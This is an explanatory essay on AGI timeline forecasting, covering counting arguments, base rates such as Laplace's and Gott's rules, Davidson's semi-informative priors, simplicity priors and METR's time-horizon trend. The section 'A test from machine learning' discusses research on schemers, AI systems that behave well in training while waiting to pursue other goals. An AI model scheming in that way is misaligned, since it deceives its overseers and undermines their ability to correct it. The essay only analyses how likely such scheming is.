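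A lock with 1,000 dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10^1,000 combinations, so a burglar who tries them at random has almost no chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at the right number, the lock still has 10^1,000 combinations, but the burglar can open it by testing at most 10,000 positions.

The number of possible programs is therefore a poor guide to how hard AGI is to find. It matters more whether researchers can tell when they are partway there. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI training misses ideas that take a long time to show results. If he is right, some steps toward AGI give no sign of progress, which is a good reason to expect a long search.

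Gyges makes a similar complaint about the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. The theorems are correct, but the problems people want to solve are not a random sample of all possible problems, and many resemble one another.

Gyges also criticizes a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning the computation would take impossibly long. They estimate that there are about 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. Gyges replies that almost all of these are nonsense that no algorithm would be likely to produce, and that the same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect. This is a good answer to the count, but a full answer to the claimed proof would also have to identify the assumption or step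 that fails.

### Why would progress stop at human level?

In his dialogue with Benson-Tilsen, Demski made a counting argument for short timelines. He said that "it would seem like an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level". He compared GPT-1's writing (2018) to an elementary-school pupil's, GPT-4's (2023) to an undergraduate's, and Claude 3 Opus's (2024) to a graduate student's. He admitted many exceptions, such as GPT-4's mistakes in basic arithmetic, but he thought that, by simple extrapolation, AI would soon surpass the best humans in every field.

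If there are 100 levels at which progress could stop, all equally likely, then human level has a 1% chance. Benson-Tilsen answered that AI systems learn mostly from data that humans produced, so it would make sense for them to stall somewhere in the human range. Suppose someone gives 30% to the idea that training on human data caps AI at human level, and otherwise keeps the 100 equal chances. Then the chance of stopping there is

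0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.307

or about 31%. Nearly all of that comes from the proposed mechanism, and less than one percentage point comes from the count. Demski accepted that Benson-Tilsen's point defeated his argument, at least as he had written it.

Demski then argued that newer training methods raise the cap. A model that only imitates text can at best match what humans can produce in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the cap to what people can recognize as good, which is often better than what they can write. Training on problems with checkable answers raises it again, because the grade no longer depends on human judgement. Demski also cited research by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function and found that the models could sometimes write out its code. This suggests that models can infer some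 things not stated in their training data. If these points reduced a person's credence in the cap from 30% to 5%, the chance of stopping at human level would fall to about 6%.

The answer also depends on how much of the scale "human level" covers. It covers every step of a scale made of school years and university degrees, but it might cover one step in a hundred on a scale from worms to superintelligence.

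Progress could also stop below human level. Suppose AI systems have reached level 50 out of 100, human level is 60, and every ceiling from 50 upwards is equally likely. Then progress has only a 2% chance of stopping exactly at human level, but a 20% chance of stopping before it. And even if AI is certain to pass human level, we can't work out how long that will take by counting possible ceilings.

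### Why would AGI arrive in this decade?

The best-known counting argument over time concerns influence rather than AGI. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as the good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later.

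MacAskill starts from the idea that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live. On this view, a person in Scotland has a prior of 100 in 5.4 million of being among its 100 funniest people. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is one in 100 million, and a person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million to raise it to one in ten. MacAskill notes that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3.

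MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals them in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that the shuffle failed. Likewise, if someone concludes that they live at the most important moment in history, the most likely explanation may be bad reasoning. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill supposed that in one ordinary century out of a hundred, people would have evidence that seemed strong that theirs was the decisive one. Such evidence could then multiply the odds by at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

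Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assumes a vast future, although people who call the present the hinge of history often think humanity might not survive it. When the number of future people is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N over the possible values of N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. For example, if a population is equally likely to be ten or a million, a member's chance of being its most influential person is about 5%, whereas dividing 1 by the average population gives about 1 in 500,000. Mogensen calculates that a 10% chance that the present generation is the last makes the prior at least 13 orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion, though still only about 1 in 77,000.

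Toby Ord, who has written about threats to humanity's survival, proposed a prior that favours early times, because an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, cannot happen later if it happens early. Laplace's rule, a simple prior of this kind, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that an event will happen in the next period after n periods without it. Ord counted 2,000 centuries of human history, which gives 1 in 2,002 for the next century. But about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived is alive now, so measuring history in lives rather than centuries raises the chance to about 5%.

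MacAskill objected that Ord's answer depends heavily on where the count begins. He also pointed out that in a population of three, each person's chance of being the most influential under Laplace's rule adds up to only 75%, although one of them must be the most influential. This second objection seems fair for influence, but AGI might never arrive, so a prior over its arrival date can leave the remaining 25% for "never". Laplace's rule therefore suits AGI better, though someone still has to choose where the count begins.

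Applied to AGI, MacAskill's count gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that it arrives this decade, if civilization lasts a million years and every decade is equally likely. But decades differ, and MacAskill himself thinks that rapid economic and technological growth is the strongest reason to consider the present unusual. The world economy can't keep growing as it does now, since even 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He also extends Shulman's point about computing power to technology in general, arguing that rapid growth takes people through the possible inventions unusually quickly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives during a 500-year period of rapid growth that includes the present. Dividing that chance equally among the period's 50 decades gives each one 1%, a thousand times the earlier figure. Computers have existed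 for only a small part of that period, which should raise the chance for this decade further.

Someone can also agree with MacAskill about influence and still expect AGI soon. The view he doubts combines early AGI with the claims that it quickly becomes superintelligent, that its goals then determine the whole future, and that people alive today can affect the result. Anyone who finds this combination too much of a coincidence can reject one of those other claims instead of early AGI.

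### A test from machine learning

Belrose and Pope tested counting on a question with a known answer. They were responding to Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher who had argued that training might produce *schemers*, systems that behave well during training because they are waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. He reasoned that a great many goals could lead a system to scheme, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward. Because there are more possible schemers in that sense, he argued, training will probably produce one unless there is some reason it won't.

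Belrose and Pope applied the same argument to *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones, and its prediction was wrong. Far more models overfit than generalize, so the argument predicts that training will nearly always produce a model that overfits. Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, and networks trained on this task do generalize to new pairs. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these are right on all 992 pairs the network was trained on. The share of those that are also right on most of the other pairs is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate.

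Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad assignments. They rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on anything new. The settings of these networks were usually close to those that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, when guessing would have scored 50%. Good and bad networks both fitted the training data, so something about the training method must favour the good ones. Researchers call this an *inductive bias*.

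In the comments, several readers defended counting. One said that Belrose and Pope should have counted a network's settings instead of functions. Training adjusts the settings, and simpler functions correspond to more of them, so counting settings is compatible with good generalization. This seems right, but choosing to count settings rather than functions takes some knowledge of how networks behave.

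The readers who defended counting agreed that each possibility needs a weight. The rule is

odds of X against Y = (number of Xs ÷ number of Ys) × (average weight of an X ÷ average weight of a Y)

If bad functions outnumber good ones by a million to one, but training is ten million times as likely to find any given good function as any given bad one, the odds are 10 to 1 that it finds a good one, a chance of about 91%.

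Another reader asked what counting adds when the conclusion depends so heavily on the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but the true value is very probably near 60%. The same reader cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The system learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although an astronomical number of stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes.

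A defender replied that most goals are still bad under every reasonable weighting. That may be true, but showing it requires evidence about what training favours, which the number of possible goals doesn't provide. Belrose and Pope need such evidence too, because they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which goes well beyond showing that Carlsmith's count is unreliable.

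### What carries over to timelines

The addition example is a good reply to the claim that AGI must be hard to find because minds are rare among programs. Working addition functions are also extraordinarily rare, and training finds them. However, this works because people have already built networks and training methods that favour such functions. Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about whether current methods, or slightly better ones, also favour general intelligence.

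Before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. Belrose and Pope quote a popular 2006 textbook that uses polynomials as an example: almost all the curves that pass through a set of points are terrible at predicting new ones. One reader objected that people had reason to expect overfitting until somebody found techniques that avoid it. The later success of those techniques shows that researchers can find good solutions even when bad ones vastly outnumber them, but not how long it takes to discover a technique for doing so, which AGI forecasters need to know.

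Scheming and timelines also raise different questions. Carlsmith, Belrose and Pope were arguing about what kind of system a training process produces, and researchers can study that process. Timeline forecasters are estimating when people will have a process that produces AGI. Experiments on today's networks provide little evidence about how likely AGI is to arrive in any given year, so forecasters have to rely on other evidence, such as the growth of spending or the speed of past research.

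### When a count is informative

Counting possibilities is informative when they are about equally plausible and the process that produces the outcome doesn't favour some over others. The organizers of a fair lottery make sure it meets both conditions. Possible programs don't meet these conditions, because researchers deliberately look for the ones that work. Nor do the individual years of the next million, because so few of them are likely to resemble the present.

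Forecasters can check a counting argument by listing the possibilities in a different way, such as by speed of research instead of arrival date. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive in the 2060s but has no reason to prefer any year within it. Equal weight on every date gives 2060 a 10% chance, and equal weight on every speed gives it about 13%. The results are close because the fastest and slowest speeds differ by less than a third. If AGI could be anywhere from 1 to 100 years away, the speeds differ by a factor of 100, and switching from dates to speeds raises the chance of AGI within ten years from 9% to 91%.

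## What do base rates from past research efforts say?

A forecaster can also start from how long similar projects have taken. AI researchers have aimed at AGI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and by the end of 2026 they will have spent seventy years without achieving it. Some people conclude that a field that has failed for so long will probably keep failing. Others reply that many great technical projects took about as long. A forecaster needs a rule for learning from failures and a view about which past projects are similar to turn either argument into a probability.

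### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule behind Ord's prior comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely someone should think the sun is to rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and gave equal weight to every value of that chance between 0 and 1.

For AGI, each year is a trial, and a trial succeeds if someone builds it. If the unknown chance is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging *p* over all its possible values, with each value weighted by how well it fits the failures, gives the chance that the next trial succeeds:

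∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

After seventy failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of five more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 = 71/76, so the chance of AGI within five years is 6.6%.

The rule's starting point is a problem because it gives a 1/2 chance of success before any trials have taken place. With one-year trials, the people at Dartmouth should therefore have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Ambitious research projects very rarely succeed that fast. The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, since the chance of success within ten years rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

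After seventy years, the length of a trial hardly matters: monthly trials give 6.7% for the next five years, close to the figure for yearly trials. But the bad starting point still affects the estimate. Under Laplace's rule, the seventy years of failure are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year. Someone who also knew in 1956 that such projects tend to take many decades would still have a second reason for doubt today.

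### Gott's rule and the Lindy effect

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he assumed it was equally likely to come at any point in the Wall's lifetime. That gave a 50% chance that he was visiting during the middle half of that lifetime, and so that the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

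If something has lasted *t* years, Gott's rule gives a chance of R/(t + R) that it will end within the next *R* years. The wait for AGI has lasted seventy years, so the chance that it ends within the next five is 5/75, or 6.7%, and within the next seventy, 50%. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same results because both rules use only the length of the wait.

The Lindy effect is a similar rule of thumb for things that don't wear out, such as books and ideas. The longer they have lasted, the longer they will probably last. In a common mathematical version, something that has lasted *t* years has a (*t*/(*t* + *R*))ᵃ chance of lasting another *R* years. Gott's rule is the case where *a* is 1. For the wait for AGI, the chance that it ends within five years is 13% if *a* is 2 and 3.4% if *a* is ½. The length of the wait so far doesn't determine which value of *a* is right.

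Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the example of a new building that has stood for about a month. We should expect it to stand for much longer than another month, because buildings usually last for years. Rules that use only elapsed time are reliable when a thing's age is the main evidence about how long it will last. They can also be roughly right for something that has already lasted far longer than anyone expected. Seventy years would be a surprisingly long wait for a new kind of telephone, but perhaps not for a machine that can do every mental task people can.

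The result of Gott's rule also depends on what is counted, just as Ord's prior changed when he counted lives instead of centuries. Suppose the number of people asking when AGI will arrive doubles every ten years until it arrives. Half of all the people who ever ask will then ask in the last ten years before AGI. Someone who reasons as a random member of that group would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 29% chance within five. The five-year figure is more than four times what counting years gives.

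### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson (2021) worked on a better rule in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year this person learns how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. He defines AGI strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

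He calls the answer a *semi-informative prior*, because it draws on what people know about research in general and ignores the details of AI. It has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. It reflects how hard AGI seemed before anyone tried.
- The number of *virtual successes* reflects how firmly a person holds that first estimate. A higher number means that failures change it less.
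- The start of the effort determines how many failures there have been.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a fixed percentage of growth in research or computing power.

The first two inputs work like a record of imaginary trials from before the effort began. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success is like a record of one success in 300 trials. Each real failure adds one trial to the record and no successes. If *f* is the first-trial probability and *v* is the number of virtual successes, then after *n* failures the record shows *v* successes in v/f + n trials. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

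v/(v/f + n) = 1/(1/f + n/v)

The prior over the unknown chance is a beta distribution, and Laplace's equal weighting is the case where *f* is 1/2 and *v* is 1. With one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *k* trials after *n* failures is k/(1/f + n + k − 1). After seventy failed years, Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 gives 5/(2 + 70 + 4) for the next five years, the same 6.6% as before. Davidson's preferred 1/300 gives 5/(300 + 70 + 4), or 1.3%.

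With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/300, someone in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255. Seventy years of failure would lower their estimate for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/370, because they expected a long wait from the start. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower the estimate from 1/2 to 1/72. Davidson concludes that past failure can't justify a very low probability of AGI. Anyone whose estimate is very low must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take many centuries.

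Past failures limit how high the estimate can go. With yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success, the probability for the next five years can't exceed 5/75, or Gott's 6.7%, whatever the first-trial probability. A forecaster who wants to defend 30% has to count differently or use evidence about AI itself.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose someone begins with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees a hundred years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/1,100. With one, it falls to 1/200, and with ten, only to 1/110. Davidson finds the first change much too large and the last much too small, and prefers using between a half and one virtual success. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, going from one virtual success to a half lowers the chance for the next five years from 1.3% to 1.1%.

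### Which past projects resemble the search for AGI?

The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson set by comparing AGI with four groups of past or present projects. Each group is a *reference class*, a set of cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. He gave the most weight to the group of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and that experts considered feasible.

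Davidson's supplement on this class, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists about ten achievements. Physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 there was an atom bomb. Chemists took 82 years to get from Lavoisier's definition of an element to Mendeleev's periodic table. The achievements took 78 years on average, which, taken at face value, would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson lowered his cautious estimate to 1/300, partly because AGI may be harder than anything on the list and may need several separate breakthroughs. The reduction also includes a factor of three to account for the list containing only successes.

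The dates on the list introduce an error in the other direction. Its longest entry runs from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. That period measures how long steam power took to spread, whereas an AGI timeline ends when the first AGI works. The entries for solar panels, electrification and the internet have the same problem. Without these four entries, the average is under 60 years. Nobody knows how many failed projects belong on the list, so it is hard to say whether 1/300 is too low or too high.

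Technologies that transformed work and society suggest an upper limit on the first-trial probability of AGI. Davidson counts two, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years gives a yearly chance of 1/5,000, but he assumes that such a change is more likely in years with more technological progress. Because progress is now much faster, this assumption raises the yearly chance in 1957 to between 1/130 and 1/40. AGI can't be more likely than transformative technologies as a whole, so he prefers to keep its first-trial probability at or below 1/100. Without his assumption about progress, the limit would be about fifty times lower. The assumption is reasonable, but two examples are too few to test it.

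A third comparison guards against predicting too many transformative technologies. If the method assigns AGI a high probability because scientists are working on it, it should do the same for their other ambitious projects. Davidson supposed that fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and that the expected number of successes within a decade was below 0.5. This again led to a limit of about 1/100. He also used AI Impacts' data on famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Those are the best data of the four comparisons, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

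The table shows what each comparison implies, assuming yearly trials starting in 1956 and one virtual success. Davidson's forecasts for 2036 start from the end of 2020. The last column applies the same rule after seventy failed trials.

| Reference class | Davidson's weight | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI in 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | Most | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% | 1.3% to 4% |
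| Technology that transforms work and society | Some | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | At most 2.9% |
| Other ambitious technologies in progress | Little | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | At most 2.9% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | Least | 1/170 | 6% | 2% |

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The lower end gives 1.5% by 2036, or 0.5% for the next five years.

AGI belongs to many other classes, and past projects don't show which one is right to use, which is known as the *reference-class problem*. Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested comparing AGI to hard business problems, or to ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Alchemists tried to make gold for centuries without the nuclear physics they needed, and Benson-Tilsen sees AI research in a similar way. Davidson's main class excludes such cases because it only includes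 goals that experts consider feasible.

He responds by using several reference classes, including some that suggest low probabilities, and treating the results as rough guides. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by at least a factor of three either way. That alone gives a range of 0.5% to 2.9% for the five-year figure. A few weak comparisons still seem better than none, since they rule out Laplace's 50% and don't support a probability of zero.

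### Counting research and computing power

A year of AI research in 1960 involved few people and weak computers, so it seems odd to count it as equal to a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore tried other definitions of a trial. In a simplified version, a trial is a 4% increase in the total amount of AI research done so far, which is about how much a typical scientific field grows in a year. Using a percentage allows for ideas becoming harder to find, because each new trial takes more work than the last. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, or nearly three trials a year.

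A trial measured in computing power needs a larger percentage increase than one measured in research. OpenAI researchers found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition task by a factor of 44 in seven years. Davidson estimated that the total amount of AI research roughly doubled over the same period. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated a 1% increase in research as equivalent to about a 5% increase in computation. This makes a trial a 20% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

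His forecasts for AGI by 2036, again from the end of 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low, central and high columns use yearly first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100, with progressively higher growth rates. The last row also draws on estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. Without those estimates, the row's central figure would be about 11%.

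Fast growth in research has a limited effect on these figures, because it increases the number of past failures as well as future trials. If research grew at one steady rate from 1956 onward, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 would be at most 16/80, or 20%, no matter how high the rate. The chance can exceed 20% only with a start date later than 1956 or if growth has recently accelerated, as it has for computing power.

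A rough calculation updates the last row, which counts each 20% increase in computing power as a trial. Davidson started counting from the computing power that one dollar bought in 1956. GPT-3, the largest system of 2020, used about 5 × 10^17 times as much, which is about 220 trials. At Nesov's estimate of 3.55-fold growth a year, the six years since then add about 40 more, and the next five would add 35. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI within five years is about 6%, compared with 1.3% when each trial is a year. If growth fell to 40% a year, those five years would add only nine trials, and the chance would be 1.6%. Demski's claim that the chance of AGI is high until about 2030 and much lower afterwards also rests on growth in computing power slowing down.

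To combine these versions, Davidson gave 30% of his initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight on versions that implied AGI should probably have arrived already. For example, suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chance of 64 failures in a row was 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third. By 2020 the weights would be 7%, 36% and 56%, and the forecast chance of AGI by 2036 would be 5.4%, compared with 9.5% without the reweighting.

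The combined forecast was 8% by 2036 (with a range from 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method, shows the forecast reaching 10% around 2044 and 50% only after 2100. A participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* remembered the forecast as giving significantly longer timelines than another Open Philanthropy report, which had a median about thirty years away.

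The 8% is also out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, five years into the original sixteen, the probability of AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6%.

### When did the trials begin, and are they alike?

The 1956 Dartmouth workshop is a natural place to start counting, but other starting points are defensible, such as 1945, with the first general-purpose digital computer, or around 1650, when philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson's forecast for 2036 is 4.8% if the effort began in 2000, 4.2% for 1956, 4.1% for 1945 and 2.3% for 1650.

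If we count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, the forecast falls to 0.2%. This calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson instead weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the roughly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials, and the forecast rose back to about 3%.

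A late start matters more for someone who thought AGI would be easy. Someone who dates serious attempts from the rise of deep learning in 2012 might choose a first-trial probability of 1/20. After fourteen failures, the chance of AGI in the next five years would be 13%. That person would still have to justify 1/20 as an estimate for 2012, probably by pointing to what deep learning can do.

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a critic called the method "useless", denying that there is any clear-cut "first trial" or that its probability has any bearing on later ones. But the first-trial probability can be understood in terms of the median wait it implies. If trials last a month and the median is still 299 years, the first-trial probability becomes 1/3,589, and the chance for the next five years stays at 1.3%. The criticism does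 apply to Laplace's rule, which gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a day or a decade.

The critic's doubt about later trials is harder to answer. The method assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. But real research builds on earlier results, and a war or a ban could change the chance suddenly. Davidson tested alternatives in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the yearly chance is very low at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He kept the chance of success within the first hundred years at about 25% in every model. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, the yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's after about fifty years.

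The models agree because none of them includes information about how many steps remain. The person in isolation can't rule out that only the last step is left. Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagree about how many steps remain. Davidson's reply therefore answers the objection only for someone who has no opinion about the remaining steps.

### Seventy years of failure and partial success

The person in isolation learns each year only that AGI has not arrived. They would learn the same thing whether AI researchers had produced nothing since 1956 or a system that fell just short of AGI. Davidson deliberately left out such partial successes, though he acknowledged that some people consider them the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, including partial successes might raise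 the forecasts instead, depending on how strongly current systems suggest that AGI is near.

The method is also too imprecise to distinguish between similar milestones. Nobody can judge from the history of chemistry whether the first-trial probability should be 1/300 for an automated coder and 1/400 for a system that beats top experts at everything. Yet forecasters who use detailed models often predict that such milestones will be reached years apart.

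A base rate is most useful as the prior in the odds calculation. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the odds of AGI within five years are about 1 to 74. To reach Demski's 30%, the evidence about AI systems would have to multiply those odds by about 32. This comparison is approximate because his forecast used a more demanding milestone and slightly different dates. If he started from the 6% that comes from counting growth in computing power, he would need a factor of only about seven, but he could not then count that growth again as evidence.

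Benson-Tilsen's estimates are much closer to the base rate. A first-trial probability of about 1/430 gives his 1%, and about 1/930 gives his 0.5%. Both first-trial probabilities are within Davidson's range, so he can hold either estimate without an unusual prior, as long as AI progress so far has given him almost no reason to raise it.

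## Does simplicity favour a trend that continues?

Most people who expect AGI soon start from what AI systems can do, which Davidson's person in isolation never learns. They plot some measure of AI ability against time, find that it has risen steadily for years, and extend the line. They often justify this by saying that a trend that continues is a simpler hypothesis than one that breaks.

### Occam's razor as a rule about probability

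Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. The corresponding rule about probability is a *simplicity prior*, which gives hypotheses with shorter descriptions more credence before anyone looks at the data.

Some preference for simpler hypotheses is unavoidable. The probabilities of all hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, and there are infinitely many hypotheses but only a limited number with short descriptions, so very long hypotheses must each get very little credence. But this doesn't determine how quickly credence should fall with length, or which of two fairly short hypotheses, such as a straight line and a line with one bend, should get more.

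In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff gave the rule an exact form. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of observations, and gave a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 110-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of a 100-bit one. To predict the next observation, one discards every program that got an earlier observation wrong and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

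Nobody can carry out this calculation exactly. Some programs run for ever without printing the next observation, and a proof that Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no general method can identify all of them. A computer can improve its approximation by running more programs for longer, but it can't establish how close it is to the exact answer. Forecasters instead use substitutes such as counting the adjustable numbers in a curve.

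The weights also depend on the programming language. A hypothesis that takes 50 bits in one language may take 60 in another that lacks a convenient command. The difference is limited because a program in one language will run in the other with a translator in front of it. Even if the translators were only 10 bits long in each direction, which is much shorter than real ones, switching languages could change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million.

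If one hypothesis starts out a million times less probable than another but makes each observation twice as likely, about 20 observations are enough to make the two equally probable. But if both hypotheses predict the same observations, no amount of data will change their relative probability. People who disagree about whether a trend will continue usually have this problem, because their hypotheses predict the same past data.

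### Grue, and what "the trend continues" means

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that what counts as "things going on as before" depends on the words used to describe them. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who expects emeralds to stay green and someone who expects them to stay grue both expect the pattern to continue, but they disagree about the colour of emeralds first examined from 2030 on.

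"Green" looks simpler than "grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But a community could grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if someone examines them before 2030 and green otherwise. These people would define "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Few people think this makes the two predictions equally good, but it does mean that anyone who prefers continuity needs a reason for choosing one description over another.

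Forecasters of AI face a milder version of Goodman's problem. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. One person might extend this record by keeping the doubling time at 135 days, and another by letting it keep shrinking. Someone who thinks 2025 was a lucky year might go back to 210. All three could say they expect the trend to continue.

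### How METR measures time horizons

Greenblatt's figures come from METR, whose chart of task lengths is probably the most widely cited evidence for short timelines. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure behind the trend, the *50% time horizon*. A system's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system runs. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

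METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score each one. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the AI. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For others, METR relies on experts' estimates or the time testers took. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

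METR then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the horizon and a task takes humans a time *t*, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. This is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

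In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the best model's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. They wrote that if this trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to do many tasks that take people a month. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 7.6 doublings from 50 minutes and would take a little over four years to reach at that rate.

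### Three doubling times from one chart

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced these measurements with Time Horizon 1.1, which uses a larger set of 228 tasks. METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the trend became much steeper, especially for recent models. The table shows how long it would take, at each doubling time, for the time horizon to grow from 16 hours to a work-month, and to ten years of work (20,000 hours).

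| Doubling time | Tasks and models | 16 hours to a work-month | 16 hours to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Original tasks, models since 2019 | 700 days | 5.8 years |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 440 days | 3.7 years |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 300 days | 2.5 years |

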